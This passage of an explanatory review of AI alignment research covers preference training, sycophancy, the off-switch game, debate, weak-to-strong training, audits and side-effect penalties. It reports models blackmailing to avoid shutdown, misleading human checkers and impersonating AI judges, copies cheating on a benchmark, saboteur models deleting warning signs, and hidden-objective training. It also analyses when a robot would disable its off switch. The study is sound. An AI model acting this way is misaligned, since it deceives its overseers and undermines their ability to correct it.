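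π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, B's reward is higher by 1, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the odds of B by e, which raises B's share to 40%. A weaker penalty, β = 0.5, would raise it to 65%.

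The calculation also works backwards. With β at 1, the probability of B ends up 2.02 times as high as before, and the probability of A ends up 0.74 times as high. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.70 and −0.30, and the difference between them is 1, the reward gap we started with. In general,

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is expensive to compute because it involves every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the gap. That leaves a formula for people's choices that contains only the language model's own probabilities. Developers can train the language model on the comparisons directly, by minimising the average of

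−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))),

where w is the answer that people chose, l is the one they rejected, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Each adjustment makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustments are largest where the model ranks the two answers the wrong way round. Without this weighting, Rafailov and colleagues found, the model's output could degenerate.

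In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising, and answering in a conversation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training much simpler and more stable. But DPO learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so it inherits any bias in them.

### When raters reward what looks good

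People usually judge an answer when they read it, and may find out only later whether it was useful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such judgments rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two do.

Their remedy is to delay the judgment. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the discovery that the television isn't 8K, and the rater then judges the conversation. Liang and colleagues compared chatbots trained in the two ways by having 200 people use them in ten shopping scenarios:

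| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight away (out of 5) | Rating in hindsight | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The true value is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with cheaper products scoring higher. Customers were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so a company that looked only at the first column would have seen no reason to change its training.

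The experiment was an easy test of the remedy, because nobody had to use the television afterwards and each customer had a single requirement that was simple to check. Simulating the results of career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of events may need a more elaborate simulation. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the simulated facts don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve them by exaggerating.

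Raters can also encourage sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula for the best policy to work out when training makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise. If agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, and the model ends up agreeing 54% of the time. A model that started out agreeing 1% of the time would reach only about 3%, so the same bias does much less harm to a model that already corrects the mistake reliably. If correcting earned more reward, training would make the model less sycophantic.

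Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour sycophancy by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. RLHF therefore doesn't have to produce sycophancy, but these reward models favoured it on a significant share of prompts.

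Raters may prefer an answer because it is supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes do the most harm when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this. Developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that this check can fail, because people who work under the same conditions may acquire the same bias. If a tight quota makes every rater skim, for example, they may all prefer the answer that looks best at a glance.

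Developers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing, so the model would still agree 30% of the time after training. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model less than any other correction that keeps sycophancy from rising. But to apply the penalty, developers need to know which beliefs are false and have a program that can recognise agreement, which people often express indirectly. The model may also learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

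All these repairs assume that a person with the right information and no bias could judge the answer correctly, which isn't true of work that is too hard for people to check.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

People also reveal what they want by what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward that a person seems to be maximising from her behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. The paper gives the robot the fixed aim of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be, so that it doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

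The main objection, which Gabriel also raised against revealed preferences, is that many different preferences fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. Some early methods used a rule of thumb to pick one of the rewards that fitted. People also make mistakes. If a woman takes the long way to work, she may enjoy the view or she may not know the short cut, and a robot that assumes she always chooses perfectly will never consider the second explanation.

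Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose letting a person teach a robot through an *assistance game*, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives her a reason to explain and demonstrate what she wants, and the robot a reason to ask.

In one example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot will infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are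 then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

A little teaching can rule out many wrong guesses, as a single choice between two pictures did in CoinRun. But finding the exact best strategy for both the human and the robot is generally intractable, according to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They identify a class of games in which one well-chosen action by the human reveals her goal, and the robot can then plan exactly. They test their method on a simple block-building task. In the same games, standard methods that only watch people work can't exceed a certain accuracy, because some actions look the same whichever goal the person has.

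### The off-switch game

A robot may not need an exact account of a person's preferences if its remaining uncertainty makes it accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and whose objective is to do whatever is best for the human. It can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human by proposing the action and letting her allow it or press the switch.

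Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

and switching off is worth 0. If she knows the action's value, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose she errs one time in five. She allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and deferring is worth

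0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

Deferring is still the best option. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring to the same person is worth only 8:

| Robot's belief | Act | Switch off | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
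| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The robot has a reason to let the person switch it off only if it is uncertain whether its action is good for her, because her decision is useful to it only as information. If it is uncertain, her pressing the switch is evidence that the action was bad. If it is certain, it learns nothing from her decision. It then gains nothing by waiting if she never errs, and it has a reason to disable the switch if she sometimes does, even though its only aim is to help her.

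With these payoffs and a person who errs one time in five, the robot does better to act than to defer once it is more than 89% sure that the action is good. If she errs one time in twenty, the threshold is about 97%. Deferring also helps only if her decisions depend on the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth −1 to the uncertain robot, and it would do better to switch itself off.

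Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. But they don't think a machine should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

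A machine that is too uncertain about what people want isn't much use to them, which limits how far designers can rely on uncertainty to make it safe. In the model, the loss of usefulness is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

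A more serious problem is that the robot has to consider the truth possible. If a design mistake makes it certain that a harmful action is worth +10, it will act, as in the bottom row of the table. The robot also has less reason to defer as it learns more about the person. That is harmless if it has learned correctly, but people want an off switch mainly for the cases where it hasn't. The game shows what would make a rational machine accept correction, but it doesn't show that any existing method of training language models produces such a machine.

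### Are preferences enough?

RLHF and assistance games both take people's preferences as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this "preferentist" approach and challenges three assumptions behind it: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI should therefore match the preferences of one or more people.

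The Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish an even split over a moral question from indifference. If half the raters strongly favour answer A on moral grounds and the other half just as strongly favour B, the formula gives the two answers equal rewards, as it would if nobody cared which one the model gave. This is partly a question of whose preferences count, but one person can also be torn between two duties, and a record of her choices won't show whether she is torn or indifferent.

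Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. People already judge professionals by the standards of their role. For example, a good accountant won't help a client hide income, however strongly the client prefers it.

In RLHF, developers can ask raters which answer is more accurate, or which one a good accountant would give, instead of which one they like. The same mathematics then applies to judgments about how well an answer meets a standard, but someone still has to define that standard.

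### Written principles

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a written list of principles. In Liang and colleagues' summary, a language model does the work of human raters, giving feedback on answers and refining them. Developers train a reward model on the results and use it for reinforcement learning. To change a principle, the company can edit the text and have the language model judge the answers again, without recruiting new raters.

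Liang and colleagues cite evidence that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules could avoid raters' biases. But AI judges can have the same weakness as human ones. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, a language model judged the chatbot during training by playing a customer who couldn't see the true product details, and the chatbot still learned to mislead. Constitutional AI still reduces its principles to a single score, so it only partly answers Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection.

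Several companies now publish a *model specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. OpenAI released one in May 2024, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to provide one. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude, treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

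Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code focuses on keeping people in control and that the company wants it to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a kind of constitution for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

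These documents are useful even before anyone trains a model on them, because they record what a company intended before it saw the results, which is what Großmann requires for a fair judgment of misalignment. However, they fall short of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal if a company writes the standards itself without negotiating them with the people affected.

### Training models on the reasons

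A model can learn to behave well in a set of examples without learning the principle behind them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved, on average, across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

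| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour made only a modest difference, but examples that included good reasons made a large one. The most impressive were the advice examples, in which the AI faced no temptation itself and only talked to somebody who did. They were very unlike the tests, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about test-like situations.

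The quality of the reasons also mattered. To make the advice examples, Claude wrote an answer, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit better. When the researchers skipped the rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text including documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably, rather than examples of an assistant's answers. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, so the training did more than briefly hide the old behaviour. The researchers recognise that a model may learn to recite its constitution without adopting it. Documents taught facts about the constitution better than conversations did, but their advantage was less clear on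 open-ended questions that tested behaviour.

Another article about this work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never used blackmail in Anthropic's test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This result is less informative for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios so similar to a test removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

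Training on documents can also raise test scores for the wrong reason. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of how safety tests work refused more harmful requests on such tests. Knowledge of the tests explains Kutasov and colleagues' results less well, since their stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests, and the original models had finished learning from general text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Still, one company did this research on its own models, and most of the figures come from a few fictional situations.

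### Gaps and conflicts

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. The models then began working as agents that could send emails and run programs, which the training hadn't covered. Kutasov and colleagues think that when training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character. The effect of the admirable stories also supports this explanation.

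Developers can close some gaps with little effort. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, and misbehaviour in the agent scenarios fell substantially, even though the tools didn't help with the user's request. But nobody can list every gap in advance, so a model needs to apply its principles to cases that the text doesn't mention. Großmann describes a proposal by Keswani and colleagues called *cognitive alignment*, in which a system should reach the same decisions as a person and weigh considerations in the same way. Training on reasons is a step in that direction, although the reasons that Kutasov and colleagues measured were explanations to the user, which may not be what determined the model's behaviour.

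Principles can also conflict. Großmann cites work on the tension between helpfulness and honesty, and Razeghi's evidence suggests that such conflicts are common in the data developers use for training. Lynch and colleagues' labelling test, where an honest label would have led developers to train ethical refusals away, may be an example. If the Claude models had learned to value both honesty and such refusals, they could not act on both in the test, and they usually labelled dishonestly. Clearer wording can settle some conflicts, as the stricter definition of compliance partly did in that test. Teaching a model the reasons for its principles may not prevent this kind of failure, because a model that understands why refusals matter also has more reason to protect them.

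## How can people supervise work they cannot fully check?

A model that learns from feedback depends on a judge that can be fooled. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 65% overall. If the model learns to get 60% of its programs right, the judge will accept 70%. The judge will also accept 70% if the model still gets only half right but makes its wrong programs convincing enough that the judge accepts half of them. Training that rewards acceptance favours both changes equally, and a developer who watches only the acceptance rate can't tell which one happened.

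### Better at persuading than at being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried a general reward model and one built for the task. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program.

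| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The models learned to invent or pick evidence that people found more convincing. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem.

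Those models were small even in 2024, and the evaluators were short of time. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a much newer Gemini model. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained it on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all the trained model's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A person might not fall for such a crude trick, but developers increasingly use AI judges because people can't read everything.

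### Ways to help the judge

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check unaided. For example, a hospital manager might have to decide whether a 50,000-line payroll program written by an AI system will pay everyone correctly.

She could break the task up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes *iterated amplification* as a way to build a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Here the easier questions might be whether each of 200 parts of the program does its job. But if she judges each part correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all 200 judgments are right is only 13%. At 99.9% it rises to 82%. Some faults also arise from how the parts interact, as when one part records overtime in minutes and another reads it as hours.

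An AI critic could instead look for faults and point her to, say, a line that rounds overtime down. Checking that line is much easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which critics helped people catch flaws in summaries and code but also reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

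Developers can also reward the steps of a piece of work as well as its result. A *process reward model* scores each step, so a program that gives the right total by luck would lose marks for the faulty calculation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where many steps have an answer that someone can check. Steps in open-ended work often have no such answer; for example, there may be no right answer to whether the payroll program should have handled holidays before sick leave.

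Asking a model for visible steps isn't enough on its own. Kenton and colleagues told their model to write its solutions in short numbered steps, but the judge still gave one verdict on the final answer. Accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps, then fell quickly.

### Debate

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Because one wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose a critic claims that the payroll program underpays night staff. The debaters can first argue about which half of the program contains the fault, then which half of that half, and so on. After 16 rounds they have narrowed 50,000 lines to one, which the manager can check even though she could never have read the whole program.

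This argument has a mathematical version. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of debate rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem (roughly, as a fixed power of it), a judge with limited computing power can certify exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They are thought to include many that the judge could never check alone.

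This result applies to debaters that play as well as possible, but real models have to learn to debate and may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the faulty step. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a newer form of debate where an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, but only under assumptions about how stable the argument is.

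Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In several early ones, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read, and debate helped judges more than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters could, so some of the benefit probably came from the quotations.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the debaters had no hidden text. The 507 participants judged statements on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People in the debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went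 from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

Judges would have scored 50% by guessing, so they did worse than guessing before the debate and somewhat better after it. They started so low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. The consultancy group started ten points higher and so had fewer mistakes to correct, which makes the two methods harder to compare. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

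AI judges gained less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the pairs where the critic didn't help, the judge tended to summarise its objection without testing it.

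Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests a simple test before relying on a critic. The hospital could give the manager and the critic some programs with known faults, then see whether the critic finds more of them than she does and whether she checks what it reports. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable.

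Further rounds may matter more during training, when models can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. Validation accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. It then stayed near that peak, which matters more because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic also helped.

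The critic also needed restraining. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge preferred, and soon won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less prevented this, but also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped. Critics facing the weakened judge still made up quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic also used false objections more often.

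All of this training used mathematics, where the researchers could check which answers were correct, though they hid this from the judge. Debates about whether a policy is fair, or whether a summary leaves out something important, might reward persuasion much more.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Another approach is *weak-to-strong* training, in which developers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels. They accept that some labels will be wrong and hope the model won't learn the mistakes. The payroll manager, for example, might grade thousands of small programs and get some of the grades wrong. The stronger model may already be able to distinguish programs that work from those that don't. If so, training on her grades only has to get it to report which ones work.

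Training alone doesn't favour a model that answers truthfully. The supervisor's labels include her mistakes, so a model that predicted exactly what she would approve would score higher. Researchers hope the truth will be easier to learn than her mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the human. They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*:

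PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. With a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most relevant to RLHF.

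The comparison with people is also imperfect. Large models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they may imitate a person's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Their training data also includes people's correct answers to many of the test tasks, but it wouldn't include correct answers to tasks that nobody can do.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares people and AI models as researchers on this problem. Two people spent seven days adjusting existing methods for a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chatbot answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and their second-best made programming performance worse.

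When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no significant improvement. The copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that the copies could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test, and the results on other tasks are better evidence.

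*Trust Functions* (2026) still finds a gap between models trained by weak teachers and models trained on correct labels, and warns that a teacher's confident mistakes do much more damage when the data change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### When a program can check the work

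In mathematics, a program can sometimes do the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a proof can't pass by being persuasive. Nobody has to understand the proof, however long or strange it is. People only have to check that the theorem, as written for the computer, is the one they wanted proved.

The same technique can prove facts about software, but the statement to be proved is another written objective. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program always produces a list in ascending order. A program that always produces an empty list meets this requirement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

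That is easy to add for sorting, but most work has no complete formal description. The hospital's pay agreement may promise "reasonable" notice of a shift change, and nobody can prove that a program gives reasonable notice. Elasky and colleagues mention creative writing and experiment design as other areas where programs can't easily check the work.

Ordinary software tests are more widely available, but they cover only some cases, and coding agents have learned to exploit them.

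### Looking inside the model

People can't tell from good work alone why a model did it. *Interpretability* research tries to explain the computations inside a neural network in terms people can understand, and might reveal a goal that they couldn't detect from the model's answers. In an *alignment audit*, investigators use interpretability tools and other evidence to look for hidden or unintended behaviour.

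In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such audits by giving a model a hidden objective. They taught a version of Claude about 52 made-up biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers trained it to keep this aim secret too.

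Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the problem, mainly because a small part of the training data described the biases. The team that failed was the only one without access to the data, so an outside auditor with only the finished model might fail too. However, a real model's training data may not describe the model's flaws so clearly.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into *features*, each of which tends to be active on text about a recognisable subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI behaving in worrying ways and found an active feature linked to text about reward models' biases. A simple search of the training data for similar sentences worked just as well.

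The autoencoder did help in other cases. For example, an auditor who wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette can search the data for omelettes, but will find only recipes. The autoencoder showed that features for the biases were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off changed whether it added chocolate. Neither the recipe nor the search could provide this evidence about the cause.

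Finding one secret in one model is weak evidence of how well these methods work in general. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model for others to test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, then built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI investigator look for them. When the investigator could only converse with a model, at least one of its ten guesses was right 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped on some of the easier targets but helped little or not at all on harder ones.

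People can notice things that an automated investigator misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company. When asked to repair a program for detecting deceptive AI, one of the saboteurs deleted the list of warning signs. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five models correctly within two hours, but the agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had found good evidence against the other two but left it out when summarising about 2,100 conversations. This was an easy test because none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide.

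In all these audits, researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the results may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a method that detected deliberately planted faults in programs almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on the misleading programs that their own training had produced by accident.

### What no check can guarantee

Großmann collects results suggesting that no general procedure can certify a system as aligned, including some about how long checking takes. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods can often avoid trying every combination, but Agarwal (2026) proved that checking an alignment property over all inputs is *NP-hard* even for simple networks, which means no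 known method is fast in every case. Yao (2025) reached a similar result for strict safety requirements.

Agarwal proved that the question is *undecidable* for systems that can run any computation. No program can answer it correctly for every such system, even with unlimited time.

A finite number of tests can't certify how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs. Statistics can still put an upper limit on a system's failure rate for familiar inputs. If the system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar tasks. But if people use the system a million times, it could still fail almost 1,000 times, and Großmann argues that such rare failures matter at scale. The limit also doesn't apply if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

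These results are about the hardest cases, and Großmann accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Suppose the payroll program's tax function takes only a yearly salary in whole pounds, up to £200,000, and one of five tax codes. That makes about a million cases, and a computer can check the function's result for every one against the official tax rules. The manager then no longer has to worry about the tax function, as long as the rules are right and nobody changes the function, though the rest of the program may remain uncertain.

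Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. Großmann describes a proposal called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a program that checks the system against both. He argues that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world. The model for the tax function is a published set of rules, but the model for an agent that sends emails would have to predict how people respond to them.

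## Can the harm from a wrong objective be limited?

Developers who can't be sure an objective is right, or that they would notice if it were wrong, can assume it is wrong and try to limit the damage. They can penalise a system for disturbing its surroundings or straying from familiar behaviour, stop it early, or correct the objective along the way. With language models, they can try to prevent the model from learning anything worse than the behaviour a faulty reward directly encourages.

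### Penalties for side effects

A robot that earns reward only for moving a box may break a vase on the way. Instead of listing everything it might break, a designer can subtract a general penalty for disturbing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot the reward

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The term d measures the difference between them, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable β, a robot making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but a robot crossing a room will walk round the vase.

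Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options that the robot has destroyed:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Suppose the robot could reach 100 states before touching the box, 90 after pushing it aside, and only 40 after pushing it into the corner. The penalties are then 0.1β for pushing it aside and 0.6β for pushing it into the corner. If the longer route takes two extra steps and the penalty is applied once, any β above 4 makes the longer route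 better. But if β is 500, the penalty for even pushing the box aside is 50 points, and the robot does better to stay where it is.

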